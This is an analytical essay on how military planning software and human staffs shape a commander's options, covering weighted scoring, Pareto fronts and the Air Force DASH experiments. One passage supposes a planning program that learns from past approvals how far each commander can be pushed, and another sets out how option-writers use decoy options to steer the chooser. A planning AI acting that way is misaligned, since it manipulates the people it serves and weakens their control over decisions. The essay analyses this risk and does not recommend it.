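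If the House can amend the bill, the committee has a reason to slant it. The House knows this and discounts what the bill seems to reveal. Some information is lost, and the average outcome is still the House's ideal, so the committee gains little from its expertise. If the House can only choose between the bill and the fallback, the committee gets its way more often, and its expertise is worth more to it. The House gives up some control over the outcome but gets a better-informed bill.

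If a committee's ideal is 0.1 and the fallback policy is right on average, the House's expected loss in Gilligan and Krehbiel's model is 0.083 with an ignorant committee, 0.031 with an expert committee and free amendment, and 0.015 with an expert committee and no amendment. Expertise is worth about 0.05 to the committee if the House can amend, and about 0.09 if it cannot. So if the effort of acquiring expertise is equivalent to a loss of 0.07, the committee will acquire it only if the House cannot amend. But if the committee's ideal is 0.2, the House's loss without amendment rises to almost 0.083, about the same as with an ignorant committee. Restricting the chooser therefore helps it only if the two sides want similar things and expertise does not take too much effort to acquire.

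The argument fits human staffs well. Officers who expect the commander to rewrite every plan have little reason to spend the night checking whether a bridge will bear tanks. A commander who usually chooses from the staff's options may get better options, if the staff and the commander broadly agree on the operation's purpose.

*The Economics of Clear Advice* makes a related case for removing options. It shows that taking away the compromises and leaving only extremes can lead the chooser to gather better information, because a wrong guess then does more harm. A commander who must either attack in force or withdraw has a stronger reason to find out the enemy's strength than one who can settle for something in between. However, the compromise that was removed may have been the best plan.

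### Throwaway options and option papers

Staffs have often instead made the compromise the only sensible choice. Brender's "two throwaways" have a long history. In *RPD*, a memoir of his time in the US Marine Corps, John Schmitt recalls a battalion operations officer telling him how majors prepared courses of action for a commander. They wrote the one they wanted, another that was more or less its opposite, and a third that no reasonable person would pick. By custom, the one they wanted went in the middle.

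Romer and Rosenthal's model explains why the extra options do not hurt the planner. With the fallback at 0, a planner could offer the brigade commander 8, 14 and −1, and the commander would still choose 8, as if it were the only plan. The model does not explain why a planner would add the other two. Doctrine requires several courses of action, which may be reason enough, and a weak alternative can also make a similar one look better, which psychologists call the decoy effect.

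The trick works only if the planner can predict what the commander will choose. In the case Schmitt recalls, the battalion commander chose the crazy plan, reasoning that it would surprise the enemy, and the battalion did poorly in the exercise. A planner who adds a throwaway option therefore risks having it chosen, and an honest third option would have served that commander better.

Henry Kissinger, Richard Nixon's national security adviser, described the same custom in Washington. In reflections on statecraft published in Time's *Crisis and Confrontation*, he wrote that a government department forced to present options will add two absurd ones to the one it prefers, which usually appears in the middle. A president who knew nothing could please the departments by always picking the second of three. Kissinger also thought that very formal procedures, such as Dwight Eisenhower's, risked leaving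 the president with a single recommendation to approve or reject. Like Romer and Rosenthal's voters, a president who rejected it had no other plan to carry out.

Nixon particularly disliked receiving a single recommendation that the agencies had already compromised on. As The Harvard Crimson's *Kissinger in the White House* explains, Nixon's administration asked each agency for its own recommendation, and Kissinger and his staff screened these before they went to Nixon and the National Security Council. That took the power to write the list from the departments and gave much of it to Kissinger. He was well placed to know how option papers work, but he was also a rival of the departments he criticised.

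The 2009 review of the war in Afghanistan is the best-documented case. General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded the international force there, submitted three options: 85,000 more troops, 40,000 or 8,500. According to NDU Press' *The Surges in Iraq and Afghanistan*, he preferred 40,000, and some National Security Council staff mocked the list as a "Goldilocks" choice with two throwaway options. President Barack Obama wanted options that differed in strategy as well as troop numbers.

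President Obama still did not have the options he wanted by 11 November, when his advisers met for the eighth time. The Los Angeles Times' *Obama, war council to review Afghanistan troop options* listed four plans for that day: 40,000 troops, 34,000, fewer than 20,000, and a smaller force that would rely more on drones and special forces. In Bob Woodward's account of the meeting, quoted in Outside the Beltway's *Woodward*, Obama told his military advisers, "You have given me one option." Everyone had agreed that two of the four were not feasible, and the other two were variations on 40,000. Vice President Joe Biden and General James Cartwright, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, had drawn up a more limited plan for 20,000, but the chairman, Admiral Mike Mullen, did not want to present it to the president.

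Obama approved 30,000 more troops and allowed the defense secretary, Robert Gates, to add 3,000. He also lowered the aim from defeating the Taliban to disrupting them and set July 2011 as the start of withdrawal. NDU Press describes this as a hybrid that Obama developed himself because he was not satisfied with the options presented to him. Military Strategy Magazine instead credits Gates with the 30,000 option and Obama with the timetable. If Gates did write that option, the compromise came from someone who had backed the larger troop request.

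The case shows that a determined decision-maker can go beyond the listed options, but that doing so takes time and help. Obama spent about 25 hours in nine meetings and had a vice president and a senior general willing to draft an alternative. Few brigade commanders have either the time or the rival planners. Obama's final number was still closer to 40,000 troops than to 20,000, as one would expect if the military's list had led him to send more. But this is weak evidence of the list's influence, because nobody knows what number he would have chosen without it. He also narrowed the options himself by ruling out withdrawal.

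The officers may not have been manipulating him. Outside the Beltway itself suggests that they sincerely saw no honourable alternative to their plan. If so, they filtered the options through their convictions, and the president faced the same list he would have faced if they had rigged it.

### An option-writer without ambitions

A planning program that only scores plans has no stake in which one is chosen, so it will not add weak options to make another plan look better or exaggerate the harm of delay to pressure the chooser. Both are forms of strategic manipulation, in which whoever writes the options predicts what the chooser will accept and shapes the list accordingly. The program still filters options unintentionally, because it lists whichever plans do best by its own standard, regardless of the chooser.

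A planning program with no motive can affect the commander in the same way as a scheming planner. Suppose the commander prefers an advance of 4 km, the fallback is 0, and the commander will accept anything up to 8 km. If the brigade's program scores 7 km highest, it offers 7, and so would a scheming planner who favoured 7. Either way, the commander ends up 3 km from the preferred advance. Good intentions do not change this. Romer and Rosenthal remark that their proposer might be a school superintendent who sincerely believes that schools need the money.

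The schemer and the program behave differently when the commander would reject the plan they rate highest. If that plan is at 10 and the fallback is 0, the schemer offers 8 and gets it approved, while the program offers 10 and the commander turns it down. The refusal is useful because it reveals that the program's standard is far from the commander's, which the schemer's offer would have concealed. But if waiting would move the line back to −2, the commander accepts 10 from either of them. Urgency increases the power of an indifferent program as much as that of a scheming officer, and it removes the refusal that would have warned the commander about the program's standard.

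Software could also act strategically without having ambitions. In Romer and Rosenthal's model, the proposer tries to get the largest budget that a majority will approve. A program designed to find the highest-scoring plan that the commander is likely to approve would have the same problem to solve, though its engineer might only want to spare commanders plans they would reject. Given enough records of past approvals, the program would learn how far each commander could be pushed. This design is hypothetical, but developers who judge a planning tool by how often users accept its proposals would be moving towards it.

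Gilligan and Krehbiel's argument that restricted menus reward effort in preparing the options mostly fails for software. A program searches just as thoroughly after a commander amends its last plan. The company that builds it might invest more if commanders had to choose from the program's options, but an army can pay for that work directly. The ban on player-written plans in CSBA's wargames therefore needs another justification, such as the worry about predictable habits.

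If the program has no preferences of its own, the preferences in its filtering come from people, including its developers. The first version of COA-GPT allowed only one command per unit, so it could not express a plan in which a unit scouts a bridge and then returns to guard the artillery. Goecks and Waytowich presumably had nothing against such plans, but they needed a format that the simulation could run.

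A vendor decides which data feeds to connect and which columns to display, often to a customer's specification. The system cannot recommend an aircraft, however suitable, if it never receives the aircraft's position. A vendor may also have a commercial interest in what the system recommends, for example if it sells some of the weapons on the list. Doctrine writers have an even less visible influence. They decided what counts as an acceptable risk or a distinct COA, and which forms of manoeuvre have names, long before anyone used those terms in a prompt.

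The person who enters the task order may have the most influence over a particular operation. If the commander enters it and the software follows it faithfully, the option-writer's ideal moves towards the commander's. If both ideals were at 4, the program would offer 4, and its monopoly over the options would do no harm. If a staff officer fills in the form, or leaves the default values in place, the commander chooses among plans that reflect someone else's judgment about risk.

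Together, these contributions can produce a standard that none of the contributors holds. The developer, the vendor and the doctrine writer might each have accepted an advance of 5 km, yet their separate decisions produce a program that favours 10 km. This makes the software's filtering harder to challenge than a staff's. Obama knew which officers had written his options and could ask Cartwright for another. A commander who suspects the software's list has no equivalent person in the headquarters to question.

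A rival option-writer would help the commander more than a longer list from the same one. If the first planner offers 8 and a rival offers 1, the commander takes 1, which is 3 km from the ideal instead of 4 km. To win the commander back, the first planner has to offer less than 7, and each further round of bidding brings the offers closer to 4. Romer and Rosenthal left open whether such competition would remove all or only part of the proposer's advantage. The competition also requires rivals who err in different directions. Two programs that share a doctrine, a simulation or a language model may offer 8 and 8.5, and the commander would gain nothing from the second.

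## Value judgments in the weights of planning software

Even a program with no stake in the outcome needs a standard for ranking plans. That standard is its objective function, the formula by which it scores them. Most often the formula is a weighted sum:

score = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

Each s is the plan's result on one criterion, such as speed or safety, and each w is the weight on that criterion. The ratio between two weights determines how much gain on one criterion makes up for a loss on the other. If speed has a weight of 0.6 and safety 0.3, one extra point of speed makes up for two lost points of safety. More accurate measurements of the battlefield cannot determine that ratio. Somebody has to choose it, and competent officers could disagree about the choice, which is the claim made in the value premise.

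Programs also use hard constraints, which rule out any plan that violates them, whatever its score. Some constraints are physical, such as the fuel in a tank, while others are value judgments, such as a ceiling on expected losses. The program rejects a plan that exceeds this ceiling by one expected casualty, even if the plan would end the battle a day sooner.

### Target values fixed in advance

The weapon-target assignment problem, a classic of military operations research, asks how to divide a limited stock of weapons among targets. Norkin (2026), in *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection*, sets out the textbook version. When all the weapons are alike, the program minimises the target value it expects to survive:

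a₁(1 − p₁)^x₁ + a₂(1 − p₂)^x₂ + …

Here a is the value of a target, p is the chance that one weapon destroys it, and x is the number of weapons fired at it. The total number of weapons fired cannot exceed the stock.

Suppose a commander has two missiles, each with a 50% chance of destroying its target, and the targets are a radar worth 10 and a fuel depot worth 4. The planning program minimizes the total value expected to survive. Firing both missiles at the radar leaves 2.5 + 4 = 6.5, and firing one at each target leaves 5 + 2 = 7, so the program sends both to the radar. If the depot is worth 6, the totals are 8.5 and 8, and the program splits the missiles. It targets the depot if the depot's value is above 5, but not if it is below 5. The 50% is, at least in principle, a matter of fact, but the depot's value is a judgment made before the program runs.

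Some versions split the value judgment into parts. *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making* (2025), which covers assigning interceptors to targets, gives each target one number for its priority or threat level and another for its relevance to the mission, such as how close it is to something worth defending.

Norkin also adds constraints that certain targets must be hit with at least a stated probability. If the radar's destruction has to be at least 70% likely, both missiles go to the radar, however much the depot is worth. Another of Norkin's versions ignores target values and maximises the chance of hitting all the targets. It would always split the two missiles, because firing both at the radar leaves no chance of hitting the depot. This formula also contains a value judgment, because it treats destroying the radar alone as no better than destroying nothing.

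The formula can also leave things out. *Distributed Marginal Return* (Mammadov, Pearce and colleagues, 2026) describes a network of armed platforms that divides up targets without a central controller. Each target's "priority weight" is an input, and the objective function adds the value of surviving targets to the cost of the weapons used. This sets an exchange rate, because one unit of weapon cost counts as much as one unit of target value. Mammadov and colleagues write that advanced algorithms of this kind minimise collateral damage, but their formula has no term for it. Two weapons with the same cost and chance of success get the same score, even if one would also destroy a nearby school. An operator could still keep the larger weapon off the list, but would have to do so for reasons outside the formula.

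### The Army's decision matrix

Human staffs use weighted sums too. The sample decision matrix in the U.S. Army's *FM 6-0* (2014) compares two COAs on five criteria. The staff ranks the COAs on each criterion, with 1 for the better, then multiplies each rank by the criterion's weight and adds the results. The lowest total is best. The chief of staff or executive officer proposes the weights, and the commander adjusts or approves them.

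| Criterion | Weight | COA 1 rank | COA 2 rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplicity | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Manoeuvre | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Fires | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Civil control | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Mass | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Weighted total | | 11 | 10 |

COA 2 wins by a point. If the chief of staff had given civil control a weight of 3 instead of 1, COA 1 would have won 13 to 14.

The manual warns planners against drawing conclusions from arithmetic on subjective weights, and says it is probably more useful to compare courses of action one criterion at a time. (The Army has since moved its planning guidance to another manual, according to the U.S. Army's *New and updated field manuals aid commanders, staffs*.) A staff can follow this advice when it has three plans, but a program that reduces thousands of plans to three has to rely on the weighted totals, and no officer is reviewing the plans at that stage.

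Ranks also don't show how far apart the plans are. The U.S. Army's *ATP 5-0.2-1* (2020), its reference guide for staff officers, points out that ranking plans on fuel and casualties can make "one gallon of fuel equal to one casualty". It offers an alternative called relative value, in which the worst result on each criterion scores 0, the best scores 100, and the rest are scored proportionally in between.

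Staffs also make mistakes when setting weights. Schropfer, a captain writing in the Army Chemical Review in 2016, describes officers who see that low totals win and mistakenly give the most important criterion the smallest weight. Others give it so much weight that the other criteria have no effect. He proposes that the largest weight should be smaller than all the others combined. This rule is a sensible check against accidents, but it is also a value judgment, because it prevents a commander from deciding that one criterion, such as civilian deaths, should outweigh all the others combined.

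### Four plans and two criteria

A notional example shows how much the choice of weights can affect a program's results. Suppose the program scores four plans from 0 to 100 on military effect and on civilian protection. It gives effect a weight of w and protection a weight of 1 − w.

| Plan | Effect | Protection | Score, w = 0.7 | Score, w = 0.5 | Score, w = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 20 | 69.0 | 55.0 | 48.0 |
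| A′ | 88 | 22 | 68.2 | 55.0 | 48.4 |
| B | 30 | 90 | 48.0 | 60.0 | 66.0 |
| C | 55 | 50 | 53.5 | 52.5 | 52.0 |

If the program shows two plans, a weight of 0.7 produces A and A′, which are nearly the same, and a weight of 0.4 produces B and C. The two lists have no plans in common, yet reasonable officers might defend either weight. At 0.7, even a list of three would leave out B, the plan that best protects civilians.

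A and B score the same when 20 + 70w = 90 − 60w, so w ≈ 0.54. B scores higher below that weight and A scores higher above it. Raising the weight from 0.53 to 0.55 therefore replaces a cautious plan with an aggressive one, though hardly anyone could say which number better expresses their values. *A Pareto Front-Based Multiobjective Path Planning Algorithm* (2015) describes this as a general difficulty with weighted sums, where small changes in the weights can produce very different solutions.

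The result also depends on the scales. Under the Army's relative-value method, A becomes (100, 0) and B becomes (0, 100), so they tie at a weight of 0.5 on effect instead of 0.54. With a weight of 0.45 on effect, B beats A by 55 to 45. If someone then adds a plan that scores 30 on effect and 0 on protection, the protection scale extends downwards, A's protection score rises from 0 to 22, and A beats B by 57 to 55. Adding a plan that nobody would choose has changed the winner, even though the weights stayed the same.

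A weight means little unless people know the range it applies to. UK government guidance, *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, recommends swing weighting, in which people weight each criterion by how much the difference between the best and worst options on it matters. Even people who believe civilian protection matters more than speed may reasonably give speed the larger weight if all the plans endanger about the same number of civilians but one takes three days longer. Users would have to set the weights again whenever the range changed. Fixed scales avoid that, but someone has to decide what 0 and 100 stand for.

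### Why the compromise never leads

No other plan beats C on both criteria, yet C does not rank first under any weighting. It ranks last when the weights are about equal, though one might expect a compromise to do well there.

Plotting the plans with effect on the horizontal axis and protection on the vertical axis shows why. At an effect of 55, a straight line from A to B is at a protection of 60.8. C has a protection of only 50, so it lies below the line. That line is the upper-right edge of the convex hull, the shape a rubber band would make if stretched around all the points. As *Improving Automated Driving through POMDP Planning with Human Internal States* (2020) notes, maximising a weighted sum with positive weights always leads to a point on the hull. Since higher scores are better on both criteria, that point is always on the upper-right edge, whereas C is a corner on the lower-left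 side.

Arithmetic leads to the same answer. The point on the line directly above C is a blend of five-twelfths of A and seven-twelfths of B, so its weighted score always lies between theirs. C has the same effect as the blend but less protection, so it always scores below whichever of A and B scores higher. This amounts to rejecting C for being worse than the blend, even though a brigade cannot execute five-twelfths of one plan and seven-twelfths of another.

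A′ never comes first either, although it misses the line by only a third of a point. A commander who cares most about effect but, between two nearly equal plans, wants the one that is safer for civilians would choose A′. The program ranks A′ above A only when the weight on effect is below 0.5, and at those weights it ranks B above both, so no weight can represent this ordinary preference.

### What Pareto-front methods do instead

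One plan dominates another if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of plans that no other plan dominates, and in the example it contains all four. *The Weights can be Harmful* (Chen and Li, 2022) describes Pareto search as finding a set of solutions that represents the front, from which people then choose. People therefore choose the exchange rate after the search instead of before it.

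A planner can trace the front by turning one criterion into a constraint. Norkin does this with weapon costs, maximising damage under a series of spending limits. In the example, a program could maximise effect subject to a minimum score for civilian protection, and raise that minimum one point at a time. It would propose A for minimums up to 20, A′ for 21 and 22, C for 23 to 50, and B for 51 to 90. This method therefore finds C, the compromise that no weight could put first.

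*Improving Automated Driving* approximates fronts by solving the weighted problem repeatedly and joining the solutions with straight lines. Applied to the four plans, this method would draw a line from A to B and miss C. Such lines are more useful in radiotherapy, where planners balance the dose to a tumour against harm to healthy tissue, because doctors can often use something close to a blend of two treatment plans. Commanders usually cannot blend an assault with a siege. *Trading robustness* (2025) describes radiotherapy software that computes plans for many sets of weights and lets the planner interpolate between them, so the planner does not have to adjust the weights by trial and error and wait for each new plan.

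### Judgments outside the weights

The weights are often the most visible value judgments in a planning program, but other settings can matter more. In the example, a weight of 0.7 ranks A first and C third. If a developer adds a rule that protection must be at least 40, A and A′ drop out and C leads B by 53.5 to 48. A commander who saw only the weight would think the program favoured aggressive plans, and could not tell why it had not offered one.

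Early filters work the same way. *IFPV* (2026) describes a planning system that first scores possible routes by how well they fit the commander's intent and avoid threats, and keeps a set number of the best. It then simulates each of these and estimates its chance of success, losses and duration. The system may therefore discard a slightly more dangerous route without finding that it would have saved a day. Danger to civilians counts only to the extent that the commander's intent includes it.

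The estimate of the enemy is another hidden weight. With a weight of 0.6 on effect, A leads B by 62 to 54. If a higher estimate of the enemy's strength lowers the effect scores of A and A′ by 15 points and leaves the other plans unchanged, B leads A by 54 to 53. In Clark and colleagues' scheme the commander selects this estimate, which makes it easier to question than a figure stored in a database. Choosing whether to plan against a likely enemy or a dangerous one looks like a question for intelligence officers, but it is partly a decision about how much risk to run.

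Simulators contain similar choices. Clark and colleagues expect that a learned model of electronic attacks on air-defence radars might have to rely on data from emulated or simulated radars, because real data are scarce. If those radars are easier to jam than real ones, every plan that depends on jamming will score too high. In their wargames they used a deterministic model, which always gives the same result for the same moves, so that they could re-run turns. That was reasonable for research, but a planning program with such a model would give each plan a single outcome, so it could not distinguish dependable plans from risky ones.

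Leaving a criterion out of the scoring has the same effect as giving it a weight of zero. In Marine Corps University's training module *4-58 COA Eval Criteria*, a fictional commander lists six criteria, including tempo, logistics and friendly casualties. Civilian casualties are not on the list, although "political or international considerations" could cover them. Human staffs therefore also leave criteria out. But an officer in the room can raise a point that is missing from the matrix, whereas a program's scores will not reflect a criterion it has no data for.

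When a language model writes the plan, as in COA-GPT, there may be no written weights. The model's leanings come from the text it learned from and from later training, in which developers reward some answers over others. At the Army War College, Donovan first recommended a more aggressive policy than the students adopted. That may reflect a leaning, though one exercise cannot show where it came from. Researchers could estimate a model's exchange rate by giving it many pairs of plans and recording which it recommends, but the rate might change with the wording of the prompt. A program trained on commanders' past decisions would pick up their average trade-offs, including any they made when exhausted and later regretted.

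### Written weights and unwritten instincts

An operations officer also weighs speed against casualties, and nobody can inspect those weights directly, so none of this shows that software is worse than a staff. The Dupuy Institute points out that US doctrine has no formal method for estimating combat power, although staffs begin developing courses of action by comparing their own strength with the enemy's. The Army deliberately leaves this estimate largely to judgment, so two officers could reach different estimates and never find out why.

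If a weight is written down as 0.7, a lawyer can object to it, an inspector can find it in a log after the operation, and a commander can change it for every brigade at once. Klein, a psychologist and leading critic of weighting and scoring options, argues in *Strategies of Decision Making* (1989) that the method is too slow for most field decisions, but he accepts that analytical methods are useful when people have to justify a decision or settle a conflict. He adds that experienced officers who decide by recognising a situation find it hard to explain the basis of their choice.

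This advantage depends on someone being able to see the weights. Park, Shim and Kim (2026) observe in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* that armed forces disclose so little about their planning systems that outsiders cannot easily judge how mature the systems are. That secrecy need not extend to commanders, but a contractor may withhold the weights as a trade secret, or the software may display only the final score. In either case, the commander is worse off than with a staff officer, who can at least answer questions.

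### Values that may have no fixed rate

A deeper objection is that some values are incommensurable, meaning no common scale measures them. Suppose a commander thinks neither plan A nor plan B is better. If the plans were exactly equal, one more point for effect would make plan A better. Yet the commander might still not prefer it, and could reasonably say that one point makes no difference to such a choice. Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument. A weighted sum cannot represent the commander's view, because raising one of two tied scores always breaks the tie.

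Defenders of weights can answer that the commander has to choose anyway. Choosing A over B means accepting 70 points less protection for 60 points more effect, and writing that rate down does not make the trade any worse. This is a good answer for a single decision. But a stored weight also applies to later decisions until somebody changes it, and someone who accepts the trade at an isolated airfield has not agreed to make it in a town full of refugees.

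The law on proportionality is also hard to express as part of a weighted sum. It limits civilian harm in relation to military advantage, and the plan with the highest score may exceed that limit. A developer could make the limit a hard constraint, but would have to choose its numerical value. A COA may contain many attacks, and the check has to apply to each one, because a protection score of 90 for the whole plan could be the average of nine harmless strikes at 100 and one unlawful strike at 0.

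Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which the United States has not ratified, requires an attacker who can gain a similar military advantage from any of several objectives to choose the one expected to endanger civilians least. If A and A′ differed only in which objective they struck, a lawyer would probably say the rule requires A′, but a program with a weight of 0.7 would rank A first. A developer can write the rule as a separate step that compares plans of similar effect, but someone must still decide how similar the effects must be.

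### Giving the judgment back to the commander

The simplest remedy is to let the commander set the weights. This leaves the judgment to the person who already has the authority to make it, and it answers much of the value premise if the commander understands the scales. But *Applying Evolutionary Algorithms Successfully* (2021) points out that people have to set weights before they know what is achievable. A commander might put 0.7 on effect, believing that every plan will protect civilians reasonably well, and choose differently on learning that the best plan for effect scores 20 on civilian protection. Re-running the program helps if the commander sees enough in the first results to want a second run. Even then, no choice of weights would rank C first.

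*Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (2025) proposes ways to calculate the weights automatically during simulated testing, because people cannot examine the huge number of possibilities one by one. If the designers cannot measure an ethical principle, they leave it for the commander to assess before the final choice. The commander can therefore use the unmeasured principles only to remove plans from a list already shortened using the measured ones. A calculation can also show how much the plans differ on a criterion, but it cannot establish how much that difference ought to matter.

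A sensitivity display shows how the ranking changes with the weights. For the four plans it could be a single bar showing the weight on effect, with B leading from 0 to 0.54 and A from there to 1. A commander who is sure that effect deserves at least 0.6 doesn't need to settle on an exact figure, while one who is torn between 0.5 and 0.6 learns that the choice of plan depends on it. This probably gives the most benefit for the least effort, since the program only has to add up the same scores again. The display should also vary the thresholds and the enemy estimate, because a bar that varies only the weights would never show C in the lead and might persuade the commander that C was a poor plan.

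Showing the front would reveal C. Speed is a smaller obstacle than it once was. *Fully Tensorized GPU-accelerated Multi-population Evolutionary Algorithm for Constrained Multiobjective Optimization Problems* (2025) uses graphics processors to search for fronts, and one of its test cases is weapon-target assignment, which typically needs an answer within seconds. The greater difficulty is the number of criteria. If 1,000 plans had random and unrelated scores, about 7 would be on the front with two criteria, but about 270 with six, the number the Marine commander listed. Real criteria tend to overlap, which would change these numbers, but a front on six criteria is still likely to be far too long to brief. Many of its plans may also be near-copies. *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (2024) found that, in the decision problems it studied, neighbouring solutions on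 the front almost always differ in a single action. The 270 plans still have to be cut to three or four, and if the program does this with a weighted sum, C may disappear again.

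## When several options amount to a real choice

A shortlist drawn from hundreds of plans may still contain three near-copies of one idea, or two plans that would not work. Developers like to report how many options their software produces because options are easy to count. Economists who study freedom of choice have asked whether the number of options is a sensible measure. The US Air Force has published some figures on how many machine-generated options are usable.

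### Counting the options

Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, proposed three conditions for ranking menus by the freedom they give the chooser, regardless of how good the options are. For a commander's plans, the conditions are:

1. No choice: all menus with a single plan offer the same freedom, because none of them offers any choice.
2. Monotonicity: a menu of two different plans offers more freedom than either plan alone.
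3. Independence: adding the same new plan to two menus does not change which of them offers more freedom.

Each condition looks harmless, but together they allow menus to be ranked only by the number of plans they contain. Suppose the plans are a northern attack N, a southern attack S, a siege G and a withdrawal W. N alone and G alone rank equally by the first condition, and adding S to both makes {N, S} match {G, S}. In the same way, S alone matches W alone, and adding G to both makes {G, S} match {G, W}. Therefore {N, S} matches {G, W}, although the two menus have no plan in common. Repeating these steps shows that all menus of the same length rank equally. Longer menus always rank higher, because {N, S} ranks above {N} by the second condition, and adding G to both puts {N, S, G} above {N, G}.

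Pattanaik and Xu themselves called this counting rule naive. *Power and Freedom in Mechanisms* (2025) recounts their example of a traveller who can already take a blue car and then gets the option of a red one. The fault lies in the independence condition. Suppose one commander can only attack across a bridge at 06:00 and another can only lay siege, so neither has a choice. If both then gain the option of attacking across the same bridge at 06:10, independence requires that they remain equally free. Yet the second commander can now choose between an attack and a siege, while the first can choose only between two starting times.

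In 2000 Pattanaik and Xu proposed a correction that sorts options into groups, each containing only similar options, and counts the fewest groups needed. Suppose two plans are similar if their advances differ by no more than 2 km. Advances of 4, 5 and 6 km then count as one option, and advances of 4, 6 and 8 km count as two. If the threshold is 1 km, advances of 4, 6 and 8 km count as three. US Army doctrine similarly requires courses of action to be distinguishable, but it leaves the threshold to the staff.

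### Counting features instead

*A Theory of Diversity* (Nehring and Puppe, 2002), written partly with endangered species in mind, gives each attribute a value and defines the diversity of a set as the total value of the attributes that at least one member has. A near-copy of a plan therefore adds only the value of its features that the other plans lack, which may be almost nothing.

| Menu | Plan 1 | Plan 2 | Plan 3 |
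|---|---|---|---|
| First | River crossing, air assault | River crossing, night attack | Air assault, night attack |
| Second | River crossing, air assault | River crossing, night attack | River crossing, deception |

If every feature is worth 1, the first menu scores 3 and the second scores 4. A program that compared the plans in pairs would miss this difference, because any two plans on either menu share exactly one feature.

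But the second menu gives the commander no way to avoid the river. If "avoids the river" also counts as a feature worth 1, the menus tie at 4, and if it is worth 2, the first menu scores higher, 5 to 4. Somebody has to decide which features matter and how much, so a diversity score contains value judgments, as a weighted sum does.

Variety does not guarantee quality either. A withdrawal by sea would add a feature to the menu even if the force had no ships. A dominated plan may also have a unique feature that no commander wants. Later writers on freedom of choice therefore proposed considering preferences, for instance by counting only the options that a reasonable person might choose. This test suits military menus well because it excludes most throwaway plans but includes a cautious plan that the current commander dislikes.

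A dominated plan mainly wastes the commander's attention, but an infeasible one can get people killed if the commander picks it. The commander also has to recognise that the plan is infeasible, even though it may look like the best on the list.

### The DASH experiments

The Air Force ran three two-week experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming) in Las Vegas in 2025. In each, companies and a team of military programmers wrote tools for one part of the work of air battle managers, who direct aircraft and other forces during an operation. Battle managers tried the tools in simulated combat and helped the programmers improve them.

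DASH-1, held in April, concerned which actions are possible, permissible and desirable against a given target or other object. Four company teams and one military team took part, along with American and Canadian battle managers. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) explains that the battle managers worked through one scenario without the tools and then a similar one with them. Average decision time fell seven-fold. The software responded to more than twice as many problems as the humans alone and produced three times as many valid solutions, with a similar error rate. Practice may account for some of the speed gain, because the run with the tools always came second. The figures imply that the number of valid solutions per problem rose by less than half, so the tools mostly helped people deal with more problems and only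 slightly widened the choice on each one.

DASH-2, held in July, produced far more options. Six companies and one military team built tools to find the best available weapon for an already identified target. According to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), the software made a recommendation in less than ten seconds and generated 30 times as many options as crews working without it. In one hour, two of the companies each generated over 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems.

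That is about 300 solutions per problem. A battle manager who divided the hour evenly would have had three minutes for each problem, or 0.6 seconds for each solution. Nobody can choose among 300 plans at that speed, so in practice the battle manager could choose only from the top of the list. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the experiments, told reporters that the tools ranked their recommendations by the commander's intent and the changing situation (DefenseScoop, *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, 2025). A battle manager with 300 ranked solutions is already close to the arrangement Ohlund later described to SIGNAL Media in *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*, in which the computer does all the recommending, sorting and prioritising, and the human "will then just make some final decisions".

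The official account put the software's accuracy on par with human performance, but Major General Robert Claude, of the same Air Force programme, said in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) that the machine's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". The two statements are compatible if the human teams also produced plans that would not work. But at the same error rate, 30 times as many options contain 30 times as many bad ones, and people have to find them. The errors Claude described were also subtle. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he said a plan might send a weapon with an infrared sensor against a target in cloudy weather.

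Claude's other numbers do not match the official ones. He recalled that the machine produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while humans produced three in 16 minutes. That is roughly three times as many plans, 120 times as fast. Ohlund said the machine was sixteen times as fast. They may have been describing different tools, or one may have counted a single batch of plans and the other a whole run. Whichever of them is right, the machine output was fast, plentiful and partly faulty.

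DASH-3, in September, came closest to the planning that a commander's staff does. American, Canadian and British operators and seven software teams had to produce whole courses of action for problems such as planning an airstrike, rerouting aircraft from a damaged base and protecting a disabled ship. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the machines were up to 90% faster and that 97% of the best machine's plans were viable and tactically valid. Humans typically took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans met the same standard.

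This compares the best of several machines with typical human performance. Choosing the top scorer after the test inflates its score a little, even when no tool is actually better. If seven tools each had a true validity of 80% and each produced 20 plans, the best of them would score about 91% on average by luck. Luck of that size cannot explain a 49-point gap, but a fair comparison would match the average machine with the average crew, or the best machine with the best crew.

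The humans were also at a disadvantage. As Ohlund explained in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*, the organisers deliberately took them outside their normal training, gave them an hour and put them under stress. Most knew air operations but not space, cyber or naval ones, and one was an enlisted airman with two years' training. People and programs received the same briefing of about 20 pages, but the people forgot parts of it, while the company behind the best tool had cleaned up every spreadsheet and translated all the written guidance into a form its software could use. The experiment was a reasonable test of whether software can help an overloaded crew, but its results do not show that an experienced joint staff gets half its plans wrong.

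The seemingly conflicting reports about hallucinations, the plausible falsehoods that language models sometimes produce, describe different experiments. The War Zone's headline refers to the mismatched weapons in DASH-2, while Ohlund's statement that his team observed no hallucinations refers to DASH-3. They also concern different kinds of error, since a program that overlooks cloud omits a fact rather than inventing one. DASH-3 cannot show that the developers fixed that fault, because its simulation did not fully include weather, and organisers announced airfield closures and delays by hand. The 97% may therefore not reflect some of the conditions that made plans fail in July.

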